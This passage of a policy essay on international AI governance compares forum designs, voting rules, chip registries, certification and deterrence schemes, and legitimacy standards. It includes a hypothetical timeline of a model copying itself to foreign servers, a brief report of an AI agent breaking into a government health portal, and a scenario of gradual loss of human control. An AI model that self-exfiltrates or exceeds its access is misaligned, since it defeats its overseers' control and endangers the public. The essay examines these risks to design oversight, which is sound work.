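The forum needs a membership rule that updates automatically, because the list of states that host dangerous developers will change. SCSP proposes starting with the G20 and adding any state where a developer above a compute threshold has its headquarters. SCSP wants China included, partly to stop Beijing from founding a rival body. Companies above the threshold would also have votes.

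Under SCSP's formula, the states together hold twice as many votes as the companies. Each state gets at least one vote, and its share depends on how many qualifying companies it hosts. Suppose there are 20 states and ten qualifying companies, six of them American, three Chinese and one French.

| Country | Government's share | Its companies' share | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8% | 20.0% | 34.8% |
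| China | 7.4% | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| France | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| The other 17 states | 42.0% | – | 42.0% |

If decisions required two-thirds of the votes, the US government and the American companies could together block any decision, because everyone else would have only 65.2%. The Chinese government and the Chinese companies would not have enough votes to block one, so China would have little reason to accept the formula. A company under investigation would also vote on its own case unless the rules excluded it.

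Bayer would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation, with rotating seats and rights of appeal to prevent any group from taking over. That may suit the slow work of writing standards. For urgent risks, Ho and colleagues think smaller groups of states at the frontier of AI may have to act first, though they warn that such a group can find it harder to enlist other countries later. A workable compromise is to let only governments vote in an emergency, while companies and researchers supply the facts.

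### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *The AI power paradox* (2023). According to the Institute for Law & AI review, the board would coordinate national regulators and standard-setting bodies to keep rapid AI change from upsetting relations between states. It would also stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest and could block uploads of highly dangerous open models. The proposed board is modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which G20 leaders created after the 2008 crash.

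The *FSB Charter* opens membership of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to finance ministries, central banks, regulators, international financial institutions and standard-setters. The FSB is a non-profit association under Swiss law, and its members decide by consensus, according to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*. It is not based on a treaty.

Its members agree on a standard, such as how large a loss the biggest banks must be able to absorb. Each national regulator then writes the standard into its own rules, and regulators from other countries review whether it has done so. A country can lose business after a bad review, which gives it a reason to comply. SCSP is counting on the same pressure for AI and cites the effect on foreign investment in Pakistan when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, put the country on a watch list.

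The analogy partly holds. In both fields, a few countries host most of the important companies, one company's failure can hurt people far away, and the companies know more than the officials who oversee them. A body without a treaty also fits American policy. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Washington had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration that February, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that the United States may support voluntary cooperation.

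The analogy fails at the second step, because the FSB relies on national regulators that already have legal power over banks. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's November 2026 commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year. China's government has much more power over its companies but splits oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the country's best experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a model. Neither country has a strong regulator to carry out a standard agreed by an AI board.

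Markets also put less pressure on AI companies than on banks to be safe. A bank that regulators call unsafe pays more to borrow, but a company with a dangerously capable model may attract more investors. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, describes financial oversight as "operating largely above normal politics" because everyone recognises its importance. However, many governments believe faster AI development would give them a military advantage, which they don't get from letting their banks take bigger risks.

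Finally, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does not manage emergencies itself. Its 2009 charter provided for at least two full meetings a year, with extra ones when the chair saw a need. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend rather than follow the wind-down plan regulators had prepared in line with FSB standards. They could move that fast because they had power over the bank and public money to support the sale. The FSB is therefore a good model for agreeing on and reviewing standards, but an AI forum needs something else for the first 48 hours of a crisis.

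### From a first notice to a decision

Maas and Villalobos suggest looking at the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a state to tell others "forthwith" about an accident that could affect them, but sets no fixed deadline. The delay in giving notice of the Medicare breach suggests a fixed deadline would be safer for AI.

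Someone must receive the notice and be able to act on it. Gutierrez's proposal, described in the Institute for Law & AI review, has a permanent secretariat that can issue alerts modelled on Interpol's "red notices". Member states would decide by supermajority, a fixed share well above half, and an arbitration board would hear complaints from developers who thought an alert unjustified. Bayer adds a rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board that could meet "within hours".

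Bayer would also give the forum a way to enforce its rules without an army or court. Most users reach a powerful model through an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The forum would keep a register of these interfaces and could remove a developer that broke the rules. This might work against a company that sells access to its model, but it would not stop a stolen or escaped copy running on someone else's server. Bayer acknowledges that developers could also get around the register by using unregistered interfaces or closed systems.

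The forum would do better to start with warnings and joint requests and leave inspection and sanctions for later, because governments will set up a body without binding powers much sooner than one with them. It also needs an expiry date, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended. The table lists the main options and one plausible set of choices.

| Part | Main options | Choice for the example below |
|---|---|---|
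| Mandate | Catastrophe only, or all harms that cross borders | Catastrophe only |
| Members | A fixed list, the G20, or every state that hosts a developer above a threshold | Nine states that host such developers |
| Secretariat | None, staff on loan from another body, or permanent staff | A small permanent staff with a desk open day and night |
| Thresholds | Compute, tested abilities or events | All three, with expert revision every three months |
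| Duty to notify | Voluntary, "forthwith", or within fixed hours | A first notice within 24 hours, with corrections later |
| Convening rule | Fixed dates, the chair's decision, or any member's request | Any member or the secretariat, within 12 hours |
| Decision rule | Consensus, weighted vote or supermajority | Six of nine governments; the secretariat can issue warnings alone |
| Permitted responses | Sharing information, joint requests or binding orders | Warnings and joint requests |
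| Review date | None, regular reviews or expiry | Expiry after three years unless members renew |

### A model copies itself abroad

Suppose an American laboratory finds that a model it is testing has copied itself to rented servers in Germany and Malaysia. Suppose also that the forum has nine members, including the United States, China and Germany but not Malaysia.

| Hours after discovery | Who acts | What they do | How it could stall |
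|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory | Shuts down the original and saves its records | Monitoring misses the transfer, so the clock never starts |
| 24 at most | The laboratory | Sends a first notice to the American government and the secretariat at the same time | No law requires it, or lawyers wait for certainty |
| 25 | The secretariat | Warns all nine members, Malaysia and the large cloud companies | Nobody reads the message |
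| 30 | An expert panel | Checks the records and produces a digital fingerprint for finding other copies | The laboratory withholds records to protect its secrets |
| 36 | The nine governments | Meet by video and vote on joint requests | Fewer than six agree |
| 40 | German and Malaysian officials | Tell the hosting companies to disconnect the servers and keep the evidence | Officials lack the legal power, or Malaysia refuses |
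| 72 | Cloud companies and other developers | Search their systems and report what they find | A copy is running on private or stolen machines |
| 336 (two weeks) | The secretariat | Publishes a corrected account, and members decide whether to end the alert | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |

Germany can disconnect the server as soon as the secretariat's warning arrives at hour 25, without waiting for a vote. The meeting is useful mainly for putting pressure on Malaysia, asking cloud companies in many countries to search at once, and asking the laboratory to pause related models. For this case, a good duty desk is therefore probably more important than a good voting rule.

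The second step is the most likely to fail at present. A laboratory might hesitate because the news would hurt its share price, and a government might hold back a warning if the model was part of a military project. Sending both notices at once prevents the government from delaying the forum's copy, but only if the government has agreed to this beforehand. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo.

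If the laboratory were Chinese and the servers American, the warning would be harder to pass on. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, but it was still being planned in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel would cover the step from government to government but not the earlier one from laboratory to government. An American official who received the warning might also wonder whether the copy was an accident or an attack.

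If each of the first seven steps has a 90% chance of going to plan, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is only 48%. For that overall chance to reach 90%, each step would have to work about 98.5% of the time. Regular drills would help by exposing many of the possible failures, such as an unread inbox or a missing legal power.

Even if the forum worked perfectly, it could act too late. Maas and Villalobos raise the possibility that an international response to a dangerous system already at large would be far too slow. If the model's files take up one terabyte, sending them over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, so in 40 hours the first copy could send out about 18 more. Running each copy would take expensive chips, which would have to be bought or stolen, and this would probably limit the spread more than copying time would. Transfer time is also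 a reason to focus on preventing escapes, because a laboratory that capped its outgoing connection at a hundredth of that speed would have over nine days to notice the transfer.

### Slow risks and ordinary business

A forum that depends on alarms will miss harms that never trigger one. Suppose power companies, banks and ministries each hand a little more work to AI every year because those that hold back fall behind. Every step is legal and profitable. After 20 years, the people who knew how to run these services without AI have retired, and nobody can take back control. The forum in the example would never have met about this, because no laboratory had an incident to report.

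Some people in the industry share this worry. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and thought researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid it.

Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that other bodies are better placed to deal with slow harms. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because global agreement on them is unachievable, not because she thinks them unimportant. Her organisation could add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance later, and regions such as the European Union could adopt stricter rules in the meantime.

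This reply is convincing for job losses, discrimination and fraud. Courts, labour ministries and consumer regulators already have power over employers and sellers, and a country can correct a bad policy after a few years. Bringing these subjects into the forum could also drive away members it needs in an emergency. The reply is weaker for a gradual loss of control, which could be as permanent as a sudden one. Competition between countries would also discourage any national regulator from tackling that problem alone.

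One inexpensive remedy is to let a separate scientific body, such as the Commission that Ho and colleagues describe, put slow dangers on the forum's agenda. It could report each year how many hospitals and power grids could still run for a week with their AI switched off. If the number fell below an agreed level, the governments would have to meet, as they would after an escape. They would have no new power over hospitals or grids, but they could agree to slow down together when none would do so alone.

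## Can a forum without an army enforce anything?

Governments that agree to slow down together will be most tempted to break the agreement when a new system could give them a decisive lead. The case for a world government is strongest on enforcement. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and a narrow forum would have no army. Researchers have instead proposed closing markets, withholding chips, inspecting data centres and threatening to disable a rival's projects. Most of these measures would work much better against a country that depends on others than against the United States or China.

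### Why a promise can fail when it matters most

States keep many promises that no higher authority enforces, largely because each can retaliate if another cheats. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that retaliation requires a later chance to punish the cheater. The first state to develop very powerful AI might gain so much from a single breach that nobody could punish it afterwards.

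In an invented example, two states have agreed to hold back, and each year of mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of them. A state that cheats gains 30 in the first year, but the other then retaliates, and the race that follows leaves each with 2 a year. If both value each year at 90% of the year before, keeping the promise is worth 100 in total and breaking it is worth 48, so both keep it.

Suppose that cheating might also bring a permanent lead worth 30 every year, or 300 in total. If the chance of that lead is 10%, cheating is worth about 73, still less than keeping the promise. If the chance is above about 21%, cheating is worth more. Each state knows that the other can make the same calculation, so it may cheat first out of fear that the other will.

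A world government could punish the cheating state even if the rival it harmed had become too weak to do so. In Barrett's model, treaty members punish a state that leaves by doing less themselves. This would not threaten a state that has already won.

But a world government would still have to discover the cheating in time. Suppose a cheat always gains the permanent lead unless the authority finds out first, in which case the cheat ends up with nothing. Cheating would then be worth less than 100 only if the authority caught more than two-thirds of attempts. A world government would therefore need inspectors as much as a forum would. Its advantage is that it could shut down what they found.

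### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use trade to do the enforcing. Their scheme, jurisdictional certification, works as follows:

1. States with advanced AI companies license the largest models, the firms that train them, and data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards.
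3. The organisation examines each country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
6. After a period of notice, a country can keep its certificate only if its own laws contain both bans.

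The last step addresses governments' reluctance to punish violators. Punishment usually hurts the country imposing it too, so each government hopes another will act. Under this rule the bans would already be law everywhere, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from a laboratory's secrets. A small state that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

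The penalty for breaking the rules depends on the size of the market a country would lose. Suppose lax rules are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and losing access to every certified market would cost it $15 billion, so it complies. If a member that accounts for 40% of that trade leaves the scheme, exclusion would cost only $9 billion, and the country would have a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of exits.

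Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. Countries with large markets enforce its standards. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023.

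Twenty-eight months is slow, but a government acting alone can act much faster. In 2015, a Russian airliner crashed after taking off from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped flights to and from the resort within days.

The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body, puts pressure on countries through watch lists that can drive away investors. It assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. But its pressure is weaker on powerful states. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest mark on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force did not put it on a watch list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

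Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. This supports the design only modestly, because trade treaties often give their members something they already want. Their good record may partly reflect aims that were easy to meet, as Downs and colleagues argued about compliance in general.

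AI would be harder to police than aircraft. Airport officials can turn away a plane, but customs officers cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to handle software. They also note that the permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in safe aviation but rather different interests in AI.

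The scheme's largest gap is its deliberate exclusion of AI that governments build for military or intelligence work. A government could therefore escape the scheme by moving a project into its defence ministry. Emery-Xu and colleagues, one of whom also helped write the certification proposal, argue that market access cannot be the basis for governing military AI because it would not stop a military race. Certification could thus replace a superior power for most countries, which need foreign markets and chips, but not for the two countries whose markets and military projects matter most.

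### Four institutions built on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on hardware. It proposes four institutions, each of which rewards participation with access to advanced chips.

| Institution | What it checks | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Whether companies give notice of large training runs, protect their models from theft and test them before release | A chip registry, to expose runs that companies have not reported |
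| International AI Agency | Whether countries apply the agreed standards, first from documents and later through visits to data centres | National regulators to supply information, and the chip agreement to penalise refusal |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Where the most advanced chips are and who owns them | The agency's judgement on which countries comply |
| Allied joint project | The largest training runs, which its members would carry out together | First claim on new chips, and the agency's safety standards |

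The second and third institutions copy a nuclear arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could start buying again.

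Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology. Six to 59 companies make each sensitive item controlled by the main nuclear export group, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip are each done by one to three companies. Those chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could start with very few members. Chips also go out of date within a few years or even months, which makes it hard for a country to stockpile enough to ignore a ban.

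The joint project would bring the United States, its allies and the leading companies into a single programme, somewhat like the one that built the F-35 fighter. The United States would probably make the final decisions, while allies would share the cost and could withdraw. Belfield argues that this would reassure rivals more than a purely American project would, because having so many partners would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret.

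Domestic regulation can begin without the other three, as it already has in several countries. The agency depends more on the chip agreement, without which it could report violations but not penalise them, and the chip agreement depends on the agency for a neutral test of who deserves chips. Without that test, the agreement would probably become an embargo on America's rivals. The joint project is the easiest part to drop, since the other three could be used to supervise several competing companies instead.

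Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the danger of espionage. China might later accept monitoring under a separate agreement. The chip agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips, which existing American controls do not. Until then, the scheme could slow China down but would not allow inspections of its data centres. The other members could not easily punish the United States either, since they rely on American chip designs and, in several cases, American military protection. Belfield also expects the scheme to take years or decades to build.

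### What inspectors could and could not see

Both schemes work only if outsiders can count compute. Epoch AI already makes rough estimates without a treaty, but no international body yet keeps a registry that would fill the gaps in them.

Belfield describes how a chip registry might work. Each advanced chip would have an identity number, and every sale would be recorded, so the last registered owner would have to account for a missing chip. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If the registry listed ten million chips and someone had diverted 32,000 of them to a secret data centre, inspectors who asked to see 935 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

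A chip could also help prove its location. An inspector's computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the chip is 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims, the round trip will take at least 80 milliseconds longer. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A similar test can show whether a chip is idle. A chip that fails to complete a demanding calculation in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The inspector does not learn what the chip is working on, which matters to companies with secrets to protect.

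The largest data centres are hard to hide. Belfield cites a 960-megawatt American site beside a nuclear plant, and expects the biggest training runs of 2030 to need about five times as much power.

Smaller training runs are much harder to find, and a model that needs a large run today may need only a small one in a few years. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train a dangerous model and how much power they would draw, leaving out cooling. It assumes that training takes 10^26 calculations, the level at which several governments in 2024 began to apply extra scrutiny. It also assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and draws 0.7 kilowatts, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. The second row applies the tenfold fall in required compute every two years that Ho and colleagues cited.

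| Training methods | Finished in 90 days | Finished in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 32,000 chips, 23 megawatts | 7,900 chips, 5.5 megawatts |
| Ten times as efficient, two years later | 3,200 chips, 2.3 megawatts | 790 chips, 0.6 megawatts |

The last entry is below the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence for a data centre. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the real number would be even lower. A regulator could lower the threshold, but each reduction would subject more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to licensing.

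Nobody can count better training methods the way they count chips, because a method can exist as a few pages of code or in a researcher's head, and a thief can copy it without anything going missing. A developer can also split a training run among several sites, each below the threshold. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train this way, a delay that would hardly stop a determined state. He acknowledges that his plan would be much less attractive if distributed training or algorithms improved enough.

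Even a perfect count of chips would not show what a model does after training. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal from a well-known company's systems, no chips were missing. Governments may also resist inspection because a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, may stop working once the other side has seen it.

Inspectors also have to discover violations early enough for governments to stop them. Emery-Xu and colleagues would judge any inspection scheme partly by how long it takes to detect a violation, how long the violator needs to succeed, and whether others can stop the violator before then. If inspectors notice a 90-day training run on day 60, and governments need 45 days to agree on a response, they will act 15 days after the model is finished. Refusing to sell the violator more chips would not take away the ones it already has. Trade and chip bans are therefore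 better at keeping a country from reaching the frontier over several years than at stopping one that is weeks from a breakthrough.

### Where weaker rules run out

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules and when they apply.

| Stage | Professions and companies | National governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Shared limits on research | Limits that each state enforces at home | Inspection by an international agency |
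| Spread | Norms about what to publish | Export controls and non-proliferation | An international monopoly |
| Use | Voluntary standards | National safety standards | International regulation |

They judge rules backed only by professional disapproval to be too weak wherever cheating brings great wealth or power. Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The rules shaped the field for years, but professional disapproval did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. An AI conference modeled on Asilomar produced a list of principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. National standards are stronger because courts can enforce them, and they suit matters such as privacy, where one country's lax rules mostly hurt its own people. In a race, however, the careful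 country may fall behind.

For military AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues see four options that might work: a non-proliferation club, monitored limits on development, an international monopoly, and the dominance of a single power. They consider the club the most feasible because the strongest states give up the least, keeping the technology while stopping others from getting it. But its members may keep racing each other. The nuclear powers could agree to cut their arsenals because one more warhead added little once each side could survive an attack and strike back. If every advance in AI is valuable enough for members to accept more risk to get it, even a club of two could cause a catastrophe.

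Monitored limits would bind the forum's own members, and the historical record on such limits is discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When the great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, they already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. That treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it flagrantly. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable.

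Their list of treaties includes a more hopeful case. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles and to let each other's inspectors check. Both kept other missiles that could reach the same targets, so the treaty still fits their rule. But it shows that rival powers can tolerate foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites.

An international monopoly would need less inspection. One body would control the essential inputs and do the most advanced work, so inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else had the means to do it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report recommended this for nuclear energy because it found no security in a system that relied on inspection. To keep the body from dominating its members, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building its data centres where any major power could destroy them. Of all the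 substitutes for a superior power, a monopoly comes closest, though its power would extend only to AI. But the leading states would first have to give up their own projects, which they refused to do with nuclear energy.

### Threats against a rival's projects

States can deter one another without any such surrender. In a work that Hatz reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each leading state would be able to attack the infrastructure behind a rival's AI project. None would then try to gain dominance through superintelligence, because each would expect a rival to disable its project first. This could restrain even a government that did not want to cooperate.

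Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, use deterrence for the opposite purpose. They suggest that rival AI powers could live in relative peace if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two proposals undermine each other, because Beijing's threat to attack an American data centre is less believable if it expects severe retaliation. Governments could combine the two only by agreeing on which projects were legitimate targets, and a forum would be a sensible place to negotiate that.

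Escalation is the main danger. Belfield argues that a state which cannot win the race has three choices: accept the leader's dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion. Coercion could mean sanctions, espionage, cyberattacks, a blockade or threats of military strikes. If the milder measures failed, a government might feel pressed to use the harsher ones, and its rival could mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

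Attacking the wrong target would be dangerous too. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of customers may look much like one that is training a system for military dominance. If the chance of an attack on a harmless project were 5% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40%.

Threats also give governments a reason to bury, scatter or hide their data centres, which makes inspection and deterrence harder. Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. An attack also has to come before training ends, because destroying a data centre achieves little once copies of the model are elsewhere. Deterrence can restrain an unwilling great power without a world government, but it risks the kind of war that a world government is supposed to prevent.

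### Making an agreement hard to leave

A world government has another advantage over a forum, because the United States and China could not easily withdraw their consent once they had given it.

Hardware might partly reproduce this. Chipmakers could build advanced chips that begin a large training run only after every member of the forum has approved it with a digital key. Other chips could slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new certificate. Belfield compares shared keys to giving each party a veto. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Washington and Beijing would more readily let each other hold keys to an international data centre than to their own data centres.

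A government with the chips on its own soil could try to remove the locks, and one that makes its own chips could leave the locks out. To convince a rival that the locks work, their makers would have to reveal the design, which would help anyone who wanted to sabotage them. The locks would therefore delay a violation but not permanently prevent it. If breaking them took a year and the other members noticed the attempt within a month, they would have at least eleven months to resume their own work, and the cheat would be much less likely to gain a permanent lead.

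In the example of the two states, the forum could enforce its rules without overpowering either state if early detection and locks that take time to break kept the chance that cheating brings a permanent lead below about 21%. But this limit depends on how much each government wants to dominate. If one of them valued a permanent lead at 1,000 instead of 300, it would cheat whenever its chance of success exceeded 5.5%, and a forum whose inspectors missed one secret project in ten could not deter it.

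## Who has the right to decide for everyone?

A forum that cannot overpower governments depends on their cooperation, and they are more likely to cooperate with a body they think has the right to decide. Suppose American and Chinese officials agree that cloud companies should shut down a model that is attacking computers around the world. A hospital in Nairobi that uses the model to read X-rays would lose it too. If the shutdown stopped the attack, the hospital would probably gain more than it lost. But Kenya would have had no vote, and the hospital's doctors could fairly ask who gave two foreign governments the right to decide for them.

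Political theorists recognise two grounds for a right to decide for everyone. One is that the people affected had a fair say in the decision, and the other is that the decision produced good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy.

A body that prevents catastrophes can't easily justify its authority by its results, because people can see its needless shutdowns but not the disasters that its useful ones prevented. Health officials can point to falling deaths from a disease. The forum's officials could only claim that something terrible would otherwise have happened, so they would need a fair procedure even more than health officials do.

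### A standard short of world democracy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) combines the two grounds in one standard. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and penalizing those who break them. Legitimacy requires less than justice, because people who disagree deeply about what is just may still need an institution that works. It also gives members a reason to follow a rule before judging it for themselves, as people do when they join a club. A forum that needs answers within hours depends on this, because if every government reopened the argument about each request, the attack would be over before the cloud companies were contacted.

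Buchanan and Keohane first reject three simpler standards, one of which is the consent of all states. Many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Defenders of state consent reply that it protects weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak countries generally have less to fear from strong ones acting inside an institution than outside it. This is a point in favour of even a very unequal AI forum.

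The consent of democracies is a better test, but a small democracy that would suffer badly if it stayed out has not really chosen to join. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners' interests. The third standard, worldwide democracy, cannot be met because people around the world do not share a public debate, and many of the states that would form a global federation are undemocratic.

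Their own standard has five parts:

1. **Continuing consent.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights go on agreeing to the institution. A few may refuse, but there is a strong presumption against a body that most of them reject.
2. **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
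3. **Comparative benefit.** It provides something that states cannot get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
4. **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and declared aims.
5. **Accountability.** Outsiders can get reliable information about its work and can challenge its goals as well as its performance.

### Four designs against the standard

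The table applies these five tests to a forum of the United States and China, a club of about ten states that includes both, a universal body, and a world government.

| Test | Two powers | Club of about ten | Universal body | World government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent | One democracy out of two members | Good among members, missing elsewhere | Strongest | Possible at the start, hard to withdraw |
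| Moral acceptability | Few powers to abuse | Few powers to abuse | Depends on its powers | Greatest danger |
| Comparative benefit | Large if the two cooperate | Large if the two cooperate | Small so far | Large in theory, unavailable for decades |
| Integrity | Each may exempt its own companies | Members may shield one another | Aims may exceed its means | Nobody outside to expose a failure |
| Accountability | Weakest | Depends on what it publishes | Good on paper | Elections at best, but no outside governments |

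How much the missing consent matters depends on whom the forum tries to rule. If Washington and Beijing agree to restrain only American and Chinese companies, they issue no rules to Kenya, although Kenyans will feel the effects. The missing consent matters more if the two use access to chips or models to make other countries obey. According to Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a forum led by Washington whose standards countries would have to adopt to get the technology. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, a small democracy that joined on those terms would not have consented freely.

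Consent is hardest to obtain for a world government. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution, which means they could also decline to. If states could decline, a world government would no longer have the final say over them. Buchanan and Keohane's standard is also too lenient for a world government, because they wrote it for bodies that need states' consent for their major actions and do not try to monopolise force. A world government would have to meet the stricter democratic tests that people already apply to their own states.

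Universal membership does not guarantee decent conduct. The Security Council acts for nearly every state, yet Buchanan and Keohane cite its blacklists, such as the one that included Yassin Kadi, as an example of global rules that harm individuals. A forum that could only issue warnings could not easily do as much harm.

The third test makes the verdict on a two-power forum provisional. The forum could be legitimate this year because no broader body would work, and stop being legitimate as soon as one could. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, think the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its search for consensus tends to produce the least that everyone will accept. They are equally pessimistic about the two powers, arguing that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outsiders'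 access to confidential models. If they are right, the two-power forum would also fail this test, because it would do nothing and so provide no benefit.

UN backing doesn't guarantee accountability either. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission has no members from civil society. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed an open letter of protest, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. A club of ten that published its decisions and let such groups question them could be more accountable than this commission, even with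 far fewer governments.

### How to count the votes

A world government would include everyone, but how much say each person had would depend on the voting rule. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.46 billion. The table shows what each country would get under four voting rules, using approximate figures and a world population of 8.2 billion. The AI compute figures cover the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and come from the UN scientific panel, as quoted in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

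| Rule | Tuvalu's share | India's share | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | The 97 smallest states are a majority, with about 3% of the world's people |
| One person, one vote | 0.0001% | 18% | Seven countries have just over half the votes |
| Votes by economic weight, as in the International Monetary Fund | 0.03% | 2.6% | The United States, with 16.5%, can block decisions that need 85% |
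| Votes by AI compute | About zero | Part of the 10% outside the United States and China | The United States has about 75% |

If each state has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has about 146,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India. If each person has one vote, India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil can together outvote the other 186 countries. A world parliament with seats allocated by population would need about 820,000 seats for Tuvalu to get one.

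Some voting rules compromise between giving each state an equal vote and giving votes in proportion to population. The British scientist Lionel Penrose suggested in 1946 that votes should rise with the square root of population, which would give India about 380 times as many as Tuvalu. The European Union requires many of its decisions to win both 55% of member states and states with 65% of the population. A similar rule for the world would stop either the small states or the seven most populous countries from deciding alone. It would also make every decision harder to pass, including one to act in an emergency.

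Population counts can also mislead. If governments cast their countries' votes, China's leaders would control about 17% of the world total without having won a free election. If people voted directly, their votes would mean little without a free press and opposition parties, and China allows neither. Americans would go from electing the government that makes the final decision to being a 4% minority.

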